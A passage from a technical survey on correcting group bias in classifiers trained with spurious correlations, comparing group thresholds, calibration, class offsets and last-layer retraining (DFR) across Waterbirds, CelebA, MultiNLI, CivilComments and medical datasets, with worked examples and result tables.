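A developer can tell these two situations apart from the AUROC within one attribute value, but not from the error on waterbirds alone. Many papers report this AUROC or a similar measure.

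With shifted scores, the threshold does not need to be exact. If it were off by 0.25, the larger error would still be only 4.0%, so a small held-out set may be enough to choose it.

Calibration alone would put the threshold at about −0.5, not −1.5. With the shifted scores, a score of z multiplies the odds of "waterbird" by e^(4z + 6). On land, those odds start at 1 to 62, which subtracts log 62, or 4.1, from the log odds. The calibrated log odds are therefore 4z + 1.9, which is Platt scaling with α = 4 and β = 1.9. Prevalence equalisation removes the subtraction of 4.1, which moves the threshold to −1.5.

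| Adjustment for land images | Cut-off | Waterbird error | Landbird error | Overall error at training proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or any temperature | 0 | 30.9% | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| Perfect calibration at training proportions | −0.47 | 16.7% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Group threshold or prevalence equalisation | −1.5 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Perfect calibration makes the fewest mistakes overall if new land images contain as few waterbirds as the training set, but it still misses one waterbird in six. The group threshold treats the two kinds of bird equally, but at those proportions it makes more than four times as many total mistakes as the unadjusted classifier. With overlapping scores, perfect calibration at the same proportions would put the cut-off at 4.1, and the classifier would call almost every land image a landbird.

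### Why a background would shift the score

Results on Waterbirds give some reason to expect shifted scores. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's logits for a Waterbirds image are close to the sum of its logits for the background alone and its logits for the bird alone, which they call logit additivity.

Such a sum is natural because of how the dataset was built. The type of background depends on the bird's label but not on the individual bird, so once the label is fixed, the bird and the background are independent evidence and their log odds add.

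A similar pattern appears in the hidden features of vision-language models. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports that an image's vector is roughly the sum of a foreground vector and a background vector. Because a last layer is linear, it would turn this sum into a foreground score plus a background score.

The shifted scores above fit this description if the bird contributes +2 or −2 and the background contributes +1.5 for water or −1.5 for land. The same contributions give the errors for all four groups.

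| Group | Mean score | Error, threshold 0 | Error, threshold −1.5 for all | Error, −1.5 on land and +1.5 on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | −3.5 | 0.02% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 0.5 | 30.9% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Landbird on water | −0.5 | 30.9% | 84.1% | 2.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 3.5 | 0.02% | under 0.01% | 2.3% |

One threshold for all images cannot correct two shifts in opposite directions.

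Additivity does not guarantee that thresholds will work well. If the bird contributed only +0.5 or −0.5, the scores would still be additive, but the scores for the two kinds of bird would overlap on every background.

A threshold also removes only the average contribution of a background. Bamboo may lower the score more than broadleaf forest does, and that variation stays in the score. Suppose this variation accounts for 0.36 of the score's variance of 1. Removing the background's contribution completely would then reduce the standard deviation to 0.8 and the error from 2.3% to 0.6%. A new last layer might achieve that if it could give the background features no weight.

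There is less reason to expect a constant shift outside composite images. The word "white" in an online comment changes what the rest of the sentence means, so its effect on a toxicity score could differ between comments.

### Threshold correction for overparameterised networks

Menon and colleagues proposed group thresholds in 2021 in response to the finding that large models can have high error on rare groups. They argued that developers need not fundamentally change how they train such models, because a correction after ordinary ERM training can be enough.

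They attributed the bias to the classification layer based on two findings. First, the groups formed reasonably distinct clusters when they plotted the hidden features with t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional points on a flat map and tries to keep neighbours together. Second, the distributions of the groups' logits were consistently shifted relative to one another.

In tests, group thresholds chosen on validation data and a new last layer were both competitive with methods that modify training. The new layer can be fitted, for instance, after subsampling the dominant groups.

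After correction, making the model more complex could improve its worst-group error. This is compatible with the 2020 experiments, in which worst-group error rose as upweighted models grew, because a larger network can separate the labels better while also shifting the scores more. Two invented networks illustrate this for images on land.

| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, waterbirds on land | 0.6 | 0.5 |
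| Mean score, landbirds on land | −1.4 | −3.5 |
| Waterbird error at threshold 0 | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Larger error after threshold correction | 15.9% | 2.3% |

The larger network has slightly higher worst-group error than the smaller one before correction, but far lower error afterwards. Raw worst-group error reflects both a shift in the group's scores and the overlap between its classes' scores. Adjusting the threshold can correct for the shift but not the overlap.

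The evidence for the first step is weaker than for the second. Clusters on a t-SNE map show that the features differ between groups, but not how accurately a linear layer could separate new examples. The shift in the logits and the success of the corrections bear more directly on the claim.

In one version of the paper's abstract, Menon and colleagues write that the bias "may be easily corrected" and that their two techniques eliminate it. In the proceedings version, they write only that performance "may be improved". Both versions restrict the result to certain settings. The more cautious wording is the better guide, because the method does not ensure that a rare group's scores will be shifted rather than overlapping.

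Kirichenko and colleagues also object to reusing training data to fit the new last layer, and report significantly better results with held-out data. A network that has memorised its training images separates them by class more cleanly than it will new ones.

### One offset for every image

Developers often do not know the attribute of a new image. Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, tested how far a class offset can go without it. Their method, DROPS, predicts the class y with the largest value of

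logit_y(x) + log(g_y / π_y),

where π_y is the share of class y in the training data and g_y is a weight that the method learns on held-out data. A class gets a boost if it is rare or if the method gives it a large weight.

The weights come from an objective that lies between average and worst-case accuracy:

min over g of Σᵢ gᵢ Accᵢ, subject to D(g, r) ≤ δ.

Here Accᵢ is the accuracy on class or group i, r is a target distribution (usually uniform), and D measures how far g departs from it. With δ = 0 this is the average accuracy under r, and with a large enough δ it is the accuracy of the worst class or group. Wei and colleagues prove that their procedure comes close to the best possible value, but the guarantee is weaker for a badly calibrated network because their bound includes the average distance between the network's probabilities and the true ones.

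A class offset suits data in which only the label is rare. Wei and colleagues removed images from CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, until the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. DROPS raised accuracy on the worst class from 36.0% to 71.6% and average accuracy over classes from 69.3% to 80.2%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with the same imbalance, it raised accuracy on the worst class only from 0% to 8.6%. The offset still reduces the bias against rare classes, but it cannot supply features that the network failed to learn from very few examples.

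With two classes, the method has a single parameter, and Wei and colleagues searched for its best value. Seo and Han chose their class-specific scaling in much the same way. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

| | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, adjusted | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, one offset | 70.7% | 77.1% | 44.9% | 79.4% |
| Seo and Han, one offset | 76.3% | 81.6% | 34.5% | 82.8% |
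| Seo and Han, an offset for each cluster | 76.3% | 89.3% | 34.5% | 87.2% |

In both studies, one offset gained 5 or 6 points on Waterbirds and 34 or more on CelebA. The group counts may explain the difference. If a network's logits were the true log odds at training proportions, a land background would shift them by 4.1 towards "landbird" and a water background by 1.7 towards "waterbird". Because these shifts are in opposite directions, the best single offset still leaves a shift of 2.9 on each background. On CelebA, both shifts favour "not blond", by 3.9 for men and 1.1 for women, so the best single offset leaves a shift of only 1.4 for each.

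On Waterbirds, Wei and colleagues got much better results by retraining the last layer, reaching 90.7% accuracy with training data and 92.0% with validation data. Adding an offset to the network retrained with validation data left its accuracy at 92.0%, so there was no class-wide shift left to correct.

The 90.7% comes from a new last layer, and the 77.1% from one offset for all images. The gap between them is not a fair measure of what adjusting scores can do, because scores can also be adjusted separately for each attribute value. Menon and colleagues did this with thresholds, and Wei and colleagues describe a version of DROPS that does it with offsets when the attribute is readily available, as with the type of sensor that recorded the data.

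Seo and Han's cluster version is closer to a test of group thresholds. It sorts the hidden features of held-out images into 20 clusters, finds the best scaling for each cluster, and gives a new image the scaling of the cluster it falls into. On Waterbirds, the features reflect the background as well as the bird, so the cluster can partly stand in for the missing attribute. The method closed most of the gap between the results from a single offset and those Wei and colleagues got by retraining the last layer. This suggests that much of the error on Waterbirds comes from shifted scores, though the two studies started from different ERM networks.

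Raising accuracy on the worst group usually lowers it on the common ones. In tests by Wei and colleagues, average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, barely changed on Waterbirds but fell from 95.3% to 90.7% on CelebA. Seo and Han say that cluster-wise scaling improves both worst-group and average accuracy, but their main results use scaling factors chosen separately for each measure, so they do not show that one set of factors improves both.

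Seo and Han also propose a measure of this trade-off. For each level of average accuracy, it finds the best worst-group accuracy that any scaling can achieve at or above that level, then averages the results. On CelebA, ERM scored 83.0 and group DRO 87.3, so a single offset did not remove group DRO's advantage. A rescaled ERM network did offer better compromises than Just Train Twice, which trains a second network and scored 77.3.

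### Calibration within each group

Calibrating the scores separately for each attribute value conflicts with equalising error rates. Waterbirds make up 1.6% of the training images with land backgrounds and 85% of those with water backgrounds. A well-calibrated network must reflect that difference, so it needs stronger evidence to classify a bird as a waterbird on land than on water.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, compared group-wise Platt scaling with group thresholds on synthetic patient records covering 16 disease tasks. They measured the equalised-odds difference, the larger of two gaps between groups, one in the share of sick patients a model detects and one in the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags. Group thresholds reduced this difference in all 48 runs, by 0.285 on average. Group-wise Platt scaling gave better-calibrated probabilities but reduced the difference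 in only 19 of 48 runs.

This mixed result is to be expected, because Platt scaling moves each group's cut-off to the point implied by its own disease rate. This narrows the gap if the model had shifted a group's scores too far, but creates one if the model had ignored the group altogether. A fall in the equalised-odds difference is also not always an improvement, because the difference falls when results get worse for the better-served group too. Since the records are synthetic, the 48 out of 48 result shows how the methods behave on data from that generator, not how often thresholds would work in a hospital.

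Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, keep the idea of calibration but give every group the same assumed disease rate. For a calibrated probability r in a group with disease rate π_g, the probability at a common rate π* is

r* = (π*/π_g) r / [ (π*/π_g) r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π_g)) (1 − r) ].

Suppose a calibrated network gives a bird on land a 20% probability of being a waterbird. That is odds of 1 to 4, much higher than the starting odds of 1 to 62 for a land image. With π* = 50%, the formula multiplies the odds by 62, which raises the probability to 94%. Changing π* does not change the images' ranking, because it shifts all the log odds by the same amount.

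Kina and Petersen tested this on chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the label and a chest drain as the misleading attribute. In the training data, 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, and 75% of patients without a collapsed lung had no drain. They fitted one calibration curve for images with a drain and another for images without, giving patients with and without a collapsed lung equal total weight in each. Using this method requires knowing whether each new image shows a drain.

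The aligned AUROC compares collapsed lungs with a drain against healthy lungs without one. The misaligned AUROC compares collapsed lungs without a drain against healthy lungs with one, so a network that only detects drains would score close to 0 on it.

| Network (ERM) | Aligned, before | Misaligned, before | Aligned, after | Misaligned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, all weights trained | 0.995 | 0.226 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
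| MedSigLIP, frozen features | 0.893 | 0.568 | 0.757 | 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight, frozen features | 0.898 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.893 |

AUROC rose from 0.226 to 0.73 without any change to the DenseNet. Kina and Petersen conclude that diagnostic features remain in the network and that the classification head (the layers after the hidden features) is the main bottleneck. The first conclusion seems right. The second is harder to accept, because the network was not very good at detecting collapsed lungs even after recalibration removed the drain's advantage. Its AUROC of 0.73 is slightly lower than that of the overlapping scores above, and if the scores are roughly normal, even the best threshold would leave an error of about 33%.

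The method overcorrected in the two networks with frozen features. Healthy lungs with a drain had been hard to tell from collapsed lungs without one, but after the correction they were easier to separate than the aligned cases (healthy lungs without a drain and collapsed lungs with one). The lower of the two AUROCs still improved in both networks.

Recalibration also beat deep feature reweighting (fitting a new last layer on group-balanced data) on the DenseNet, and Kina and Petersen suggest that retraining the last layer is unnecessary. The evidence for this is limited, because the test set had only 100 images, 25 for each combination of lung and drain. An AUROC of 0.73 from samples that small has a standard error of about 0.07. The validation set had only 577 images, which may also have favoured recalibration because it estimates only a few numbers for each group.

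### Thresholds for comments that mention an identity

Group thresholds had almost no effect in a test on online comments. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 160,000 comments from the Civil Comments collection. When trained with ERM, the model had an overall error rate of 5.35%, but its error rate was about 20 percentage points higher on comments that mention white people than on comments that mention no identity.

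For each identity, Surana then chose the threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 that brought the error rate for comments mentioning that identity closest, on validation data, to the rate for comments that mention no identity. The table gives the difference between the two rates on test data, in percentage points, for the five identities tested. The AUROC measures how well the scores separate toxic from harmless comments that mention the same identity.

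| Identity mentioned | Test comments | AUROC within the group | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 276 | 0.763 | 19.9 | 19.7 |
| Muslim | 247 | 0.868 | 9.3 | 11.2 |
| Christian | 474 | 0.933 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Female | 566 | 0.902 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| Male | 506 | 0.910 | 5.1 | 4.7 |

The gap narrowed slightly for three identities and widened for two. Each change involved at most about six comments, so the safest reading is that the thresholds made no clear difference.

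Surana's explanation is that a threshold can correct only a uniform shift, while the bias here comes from a small number of harmless comments with extremely high toxicity scores. This explanation fits the networks trained with upweighting or group DRO, which gave 9% to 10% of the harmless comments about white people a toxicity probability above 0.9. But the thresholds in the table are for the ERM network, which gave only 0.5% of those comments a probability that high.

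Overlapping scores are a better explanation for the largest gap. The AUROC is 0.763, almost the same as in the worked example where no threshold helps. The network does not separate toxic comments about white people from harmless ones well enough. For example, it rated a harmless comment comparing police shootings of white and black people as 68% likely to be toxic.

The test also differs from most others in using thresholds to equalise total error rates, which combine missed toxic comments with wrongly flagged harmless ones. A threshold could improve the worse of these two error rates without changing the total. The result is evidence against relying on thresholds for this task, but it does not directly measure worst-group accuracy.

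Temperature scaling did not help either, as expected. Surana searched for the best T for networks trained with ERM, upweighting and group DRO, and got 1.0 each time, which leaves the scores unchanged. The group DRO network was the worst calibrated of the three. Its predicted probabilities differed from observed frequencies by 0.134 on average, compared with 0.013 for ERM, and it had raised the scores of harmless comments that mention an identity. Surana describes temperature scaling as a correction for uniform shifts, but dividing by T only stretches or shrinks scores around zero. Platt scaling also adds a constant, β, which can correct a uniform shift, but Surana did not try it.

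Surana found that the ERM network was less well calibrated on comments mentioning each identity than on comments mentioning none. Part of that difference is probably an artefact of sample size. The measure sorts predictions into 15 bins and adds up the absolute differences between average prediction and outcome in each bin, so in small samples chance differences make it positive even for a perfectly calibrated network. There were 18,217 comments without an identity but only 83 that mention Jewish people, the group where calibration looked worst.

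Scores can also be used to withhold uncertain decisions, but this did not close the largest gap either. When the ERM network made no prediction for the 30% of comments it was least confident about, its overall error fell from 5.35% to 0.75%, but the gap for comments about white people was still 11.4 points.

### Better data or better calibration

The mean discrepancy is a simple check on whether a threshold could help. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, define it as the absolute difference between the share of positive predictions in a group and the share of positive labels. It can never exceed the group's error rate:

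discrepancy ≤ 1 − accuracy.

In a set with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds on land, the classifier with the shifted scores labels 34.6% of the birds as waterbirds, when the true share is 50%. This discrepancy of 15.4 points equals the error rate, so nearly all the mistakes are in one direction and changing the threshold can correct most of them. With the overlapping scores, the error rate is 30.9%, but the discrepancy is zero because the mistakes in the two directions cancel out.

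Tan and colleagues studied intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals. They trained small models on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from another, and measured how accuracy changed for Black patients, White patients and patients of other ethnicities. Adding data often helped one group and harmed another. Neither a larger share of patients from a group nor a closer match between the hospitals reliably predicted an improvement for that group. However, a group's accuracy tended to improve when its mean discrepancy fell.

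They then recalibrated the models with isotonic regression, fitted on 200 held-out patients. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best and worst choice of added data.

| Patients | Best data | Best data, recalibrated | Worst data | Worst data, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +4.2 | +3.4 | −4.1 | −5.9 |
| Other | +6.1 | +8.7 | −3.4 | −13.0 |
| White | +2.3 | +2.8 | −3.4 | +1.2 |

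Tan and colleagues conclude that choosing better data matters more than recalibrating. Their main comparison is between the best data without recalibration and the worst data with it, which heavily favours data choice. The table supports a narrower claim, that recalibration could not make up for a bad choice of data for Black patients or those of other ethnicities.

They also write that combining the two gives the best results on average, including better outcomes in the worst case. That holds for White patients, but for the other two groups recalibration made the worst case worse, and for Black patients it also lowered the best case. These differences are uncertain because each test set had 400 patients, and in half of the hospitals fewer than one in ten patients was Black.

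The models were also far smaller than the networks that memorise their training data, and the recalibration used a single curve for all groups. A shared curve fitted to 200 patients mostly reflects the largest group, which was White patients in 11 of the 12 hospitals. This may be why only White patients benefited consistently. Separate curves or thresholds would avoid that problem, but they would rely on even fewer patients from each minority, and thresholds tuned for one attribute can still harm people who belong to two rare groups.

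## Retraining the last layer on balanced data

Retraining the last layer, unlike adjusting group thresholds, can change the weight on each hidden feature. Menon and colleagues tried this in 2021 on images that the network had already trained on. In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues introduced deep feature reweighting (DFR), now the usual version, which fits the new layer on held-out data.

### The algorithm

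DFR needs an ordinary, unbalanced training set and a smaller held-out set with group labels. In the benchmark tests, the held-out set is the validation set that comes with each dataset.

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the training set, without group labels or reweighting.
2. Freeze the hidden features, discard the last layer and compute h(x) for the held-out examples. Rescale each feature to a mean of zero and a variance of one.
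3. Draw a group-balanced subset. Keep every example from the smallest held-out group and a random sample of the same size from each of the others.
4. Fit a new last layer to this subset by logistic regression with an L1 penalty.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are ten layers from ten random draws, then average their weights.

With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, step 4 minimises

Σⱼ |wⱼ| + C Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·h(xᵢ) + b))).

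The first sum is the L1 penalty, which sets many of the weights to exactly zero. The constant C controls how much the fit to the data counts relative to the penalty, and is the only setting DFR has to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the layer on half of the validation set with each of seven values of C between 0.01 and 1. They chose the value with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, then refitted the layer on the whole set.

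In MultiNLI, the smallest validation group has 613 sentence pairs, so each balanced draw uses only 3,678 of the 82,462 pairs. Ten draws use more of the larger groups than one draw does. Averaging the ten linear layers gives a single linear layer, so the final classifier is no larger than the original.

DFR uses group labels only to choose which held-out examples enter each draw. The finished layer applies the same w and b to every image, so DFR needs no attribute at prediction time. It can work without the attribute because the hidden features already contain information about the background, and the new layer can give that information less weight. This works less well if a single hidden feature mixes bird and background. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) points out that the new layer must then keep or suppress both together.

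### Results on the four benchmarks

The table compares ERM, DFR and group DRO. The averages weight each group by its share of the training data.

| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, DFR | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, DFR | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% | 92.9% |
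| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% | 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% | 88.9% |

DFR raised worst-group accuracy by 9 to 41 points. It beat group DRO or came within 1.5 points of it on every dataset except MultiNLI, where it was 3 points behind. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, whereas DFR needs them only for the held-out set. Most competing methods already use group labels on that set to choose their settings, and Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has these labels should also use them to fit the model.

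Average accuracy fell by 3.9 points on Waterbirds, 4.0 on CelebA, 0.7 on MultiNLI and 4.9 on CivilComments. The drop on Waterbirds tripled the error rate, from 1.9% to 5.8%, when groups are weighted by their share of the training data. Some loss is unavoidable when new images resemble the training data, because the background then helps predict the label and the new layer makes little use of it.

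Retraining the last layer almost closed the gap between average and worst-group accuracy on the two image datasets, from 23.2 points to 1.3 on Waterbirds and from 48.4 to 3.0 on CelebA. Larger gaps remained on the two text datasets, where the gap fell from 16.9 points to 7.4 on MultiNLI and from 36.5 to 17.1 on CivilComments. Group DRO left a wider gap on CivilComments, 19.0 points, so the remaining difficulty there is not specific to retraining the last layer.

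DFR's gains would be smaller against a better ERM baseline. Kirichenko and colleagues trained their image networks for a fixed number of epochs without early stopping. Idrissi and colleagues tuned ERM for worst-group accuracy and got 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, which would leave DFR 7 to 9 points ahead. But DFR depends much less on such tuning. With a stronger penalty on the weights, the Waterbirds network's worst-group accuracy dropped to 24.1%, and retraining its last layer raised this to 88.0%. Across eight combinations of training settings, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% with ERM and from 88.0% to 93.1% with DFR.

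### Why retrain only one layer

A balanced held-out set is usually small. The one for Waterbirds has about 500 images, too few to train a large network well. Kirichenko and colleagues tested retraining more of the network on the same balanced data.

| Part retrained on balanced held-out data | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
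| Last block of layers | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| Whole network, from random weights | 35.6% | 77.8% |
| Whole network, from ImageNet weights | 89.3% | 84.4% |

The last two rows show results without the ordinary training set. The ImageNet result is quite strong given how little bird data it involved, but on both datasets, learning the features from all the unbalanced data and only the last layer from the balanced data worked better.

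Even the last layer is overparameterised on Waterbirds. It has 2,048 input features for about 500 examples, so it can generally fit any set of labels. As in the full network, but on a smaller scale, many solutions fit the data and some of them rely on accidental details. The L1 penalty limits this problem by forcing the layer to rely on few features. It raised worst-group accuracy from 87.7% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 86.0% to 88.3% on CelebA. Averaging over draws also helps. On CelebA, a layer from a single draw scored 85%, and the average of three scored 88.6%.

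The scale of the features matters too, because a penalty on the weights favours features that vary a lot. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, work this out for the L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights. Suppose v is the weight on a direction in feature space after rescaling it to a variance of 1, and λ is its original variance. The penalty on that direction is proportional to

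v² / λ.

If the background direction has a variance of 25 and the bird direction a variance of 1, the background can make the same contribution to the score with a squared weight 25 times smaller. The maximum-margin classifier is biased towards the background in the same way.

Whitening transforms the features so that every direction has the same variance and no two features are correlated. Step 2 of DFR rescales each feature separately, so correlated features stay correlated. A background that affects hundreds of features at once can therefore still produce a direction with large variance.

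When Holstege and colleagues reran DFR with whitened features, worst-group accuracy improved on Waterbirds but did not change significantly on CelebA or MultiNLI. They suggest that DFR had already removed most of the preference on those two datasets. Whitening also works only if the spurious features are the ones with large variance, and Holstege and colleagues doubt that this is true of negation words in MultiNLI.

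### Held-out data or reused training data

The last layer needs to be retrained on held-out images, even though this means setting some data aside, because the network has already memorised its original training images. Suppose the toy network has a third hidden feature, m, in addition to those for the bird and the background. It is +1 for every waterbird in the training set, −1 for every landbird in it, and close to 0 for any new image. If we fit a new last layer on training images, even perfectly balanced ones, m predicts the label without error, so the layer will put much of its weight there. That weight contributes almost nothing on new images. If we fit the layer on held-out images instead, m doesn't help predict the label, so the layer has to use the bird feature.

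Kirichenko and colleagues describe the same problem as a shift in distribution. Once a network has trained on minority images, their hidden features differ from those of new minority images, so a last layer that suits the first set may not suit the second. To test this with a variant of DFR, they removed the minority groups from the training set, trained the network on the rest, and then fitted the last layer to the removed examples and an equal number from each of the other groups. The last layer is fitted to the same kind of balanced training data as in ordinary reuse, but the minority examples are new to the network.

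| Data for the new last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Training examples, all reused | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| Training examples, minority new to the network | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |

Accuracy was 7.6 points lower on CelebA and 12.1 points lower on CivilComments when the last layer was retrained on reused data instead of unseen data. On CivilComments, retraining on reused data barely improved on ERM. Leaving the minority examples out of the network's initial training recovered all of the loss on CelebA and most of it on CivilComments. This is good evidence that reused data works less well because the network has already seen it, rather than because of something else about the training set.

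On Waterbirds, hiding the minority scored 0.3 points lower than ordinary reuse, which is within the variation between runs, although Kirichenko and colleagues write that it did better on every dataset. The held-out set may have done better on Waterbirds simply because it has more minority images. Its about 500 images, split into four equal groups, include roughly 125 waterbirds on land, more than twice the 56 in the training set.

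The last row of the table gives a fairer comparison with group DRO, because there both methods fit their weights to the same training data and use the same group labels. DFR matches group DRO on CelebA (89.0% against 88.9%) but trails it by 1.5 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CivilComments and 4.7 on MultiNLI. Some of DFR's strength in the main benchmark therefore comes from training on validation examples that group DRO used only for tuning.

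Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that retraining on held-out data gave a significant gain only if the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and did harm if it was less balanced. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 separately in each set, kept the amount of data in each fixed, and compared each retrained network with an ERM network trained on both sets together.

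The two findings are compatible. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the balance fixed and compared new data with reused data, while Hill and colleagues always used new data and varied the balance. Together they imply that a developer should look for balanced data first, and then for examples the network hasn't seen.

Hill and colleagues also found that fitting a new last layer on data with a given group ratio gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network at that ratio. Across ratios, the two accuracies had a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. For these networks, retraining only the last layer on balanced data therefore seems to provide most of the benefit of training the whole network on it.

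They had started with a different explanation, neural collapse, in which the hidden features of all training examples in a class shrink towards a single point, which the majority group would dominate, while held-out features stay spread out. But the spread within classes did not approach zero on any of the four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. It also had the same order of magnitude for training and held-out examples. This similarity is weaker evidence against a shift in the minority's features, because the measure pools all the examples in a class and most come from the majority.

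The main drawback of held-out data is that it must be set aside before training. The benchmarks provide a validation set, but elsewhere the held-out data has to come from the training data, and the rarest group limits the size of the balanced set. Holding out a fifth of the Waterbirds training set would provide 11 images of waterbirds on land for retraining, which limits the balanced set to 44 images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) raises the same concern about small datasets with strong spurious correlations.

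### How to weight the loss

DFR balances its groups by discarding examples. An alternative is to keep them all and give the rare groups more weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tried a close equivalent, sampling every group equally often from the held-out data. Worst-group accuracy was 89.2% on Waterbirds and 67.7% on CelebA, compared with 92.9% and 88.3% for DFR. The comparison is not quite fair, because this version had neither DFR's L1 penalty nor its averaging. Without the penalty, DFR scored 87.7% and 86.0%, so discarding examples helped a lot on CelebA but not on Waterbirds, where the validation set is already fairly balanced.

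Stromberg and colleagues argue that weights can work well at this stage if they take account of how many examples there are for each feature. They study two classes, with d hidden features and n retraining examples. The minority class has a share π of the examples, and its loss gets a weight ρ while the majority's gets a weight of 1. The usual choice of ρ is the ratio of the class sizes, R = (1 − π)/π. They show that the weight that gives both classes the same error is instead

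ρ = R + (R − 1) × (d/n) / (2π − d/n).

For a minority class with 20% of the examples and d/n = 0.2, or five examples per feature, the ratio of class sizes is R = 0.8/0.2 = 4. The correction is 3 × 0.2/(0.4 − 0.2) = 3, so the weight should be 4 + 3 = 7. With more data, d/n approaches zero and the weight approaches 4. With less data, the weight rises quickly, to 13 at d/n = 0.3 and 121 at d/n = 0.39.

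A weight above R compensates for overfitting. The fitted layer partly follows chance patterns in the retraining examples, and these patterns distort a class's average more when the class has fewer examples. The minority's retraining examples therefore score better than new minority examples will. As a result, a boundary that looks fair on the retraining data is too close to the minority, and the extra weight moves it away.

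The next table gives the solutions to their equations for this example. Each class is a Gaussian cloud with a variance of 1 in every direction, and s is the distance from each class's centre to the midpoint between the centres. The last row shows the result of discarding majority examples until the classes are the same size.

| Method | Minority error, s = 2 | Majority error, s = 2 | Minority error, s = 1 | Majority error, s = 1 |
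|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 9.4% | 1.7% | 48.1% | 6.5% |
| Weight 4 | 5.6% | 4.1% | 27.0% | 18.5% |
| Weight 7 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Subsampling | 9.1% | 9.1% | 28.2% | 28.2% |

Stromberg and colleagues say that the corrected weight strongly outperforms the usual one at s = 2, but by their equations it lowers the worse of the two errors by only about 0.1 points. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the usual weight of 4. The correction helps more when the classes overlap, lowering the worse error by about 3.5 points at s = 1. Subsampling equalises the two errors, but at a higher level than either weight gives, because it fits the same features to fewer examples.

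The formula works only if d/n is less than 2π, which is 0.4 when the minority share is 20%. Above that limit, the minority does worse than the majority at any weight, however large. Since πn is the number of minority examples, the condition requires more than half as many minority examples as features. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so it would need more than 1,024 examples of the rarer class, far more than the Waterbirds validation set contains.

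In practice the limit may be less strict, because most hidden features carry little independent information. Stromberg and colleagues replaced d with an effective dimension, the number of principal components that account for 99% of the variance. It was 3 for a network that recognised straight hair in CelebA photographs and 2 for one that distinguished airplanes from trucks. With 20 retraining examples, the formula then gives a weight of 5.3 for straight hair, where the class ratio is 3.8, and 21.5 for airplanes, where the class ratio is 10.1.

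They retrained the last layer on random samples of different sizes, ten times per size, with a range of weights. Smaller samples needed larger weights, as the theory predicts. With 20 examples, the corrected weight gave much better accuracy on the worse CelebA class than the class ratio did, although it didn't match the best weight exactly. Results on the airplane task were noisy because a sample of 20 contains only one or two airplanes. With 1,000 CelebA examples, the correction almost vanishes, but the class ratio still wasn't the best weight. They suspect this is due to a small difference between the validation and test data.

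Several of the theory's assumptions differ from the conditions in which developers use DFR. The formula is for classes, not for groups that share a label and differ in a misleading attribute. It assumes Gaussian features with equal variance in every direction, and a squared loss where DFR uses the logistic loss with an L1 penalty. The proof that ρ is the best weight also assumes that raising the weight always reduces the minority's error and increases the majority's. These differences may explain why subsampling does poorly in the theory but well in DFR, which also averages over ten draws. For a new problem, the formula is better for choosing where to start a search over weights than for setting the final weight.

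### How equal the groups need to be

DFR gives every group the same number of examples, but equal group sizes aren't always best. On MultiNLI, Hill and colleagues saw worst-group accuracy fall as the held-out groups approached equal size. They explain this by citing an earlier finding that the best mixture for MultiNLI contains more examples from the majority groups than from the minority ones.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, examined the question more generally. Their theory also uses Gaussian features, with one part that reflects the label and another that reflects the attribute. The numbers m₁ and m₂ measure how clearly each part separates its two values. For a linear classifier with relative weight τ on the attribute part and offset b, the accuracy on the group with label y and attribute a (each +1 or −1) works out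 as

Φ( (m₁ + y·a·τ·m₂ + y·b) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The group sizes in the training data determine τ and b.

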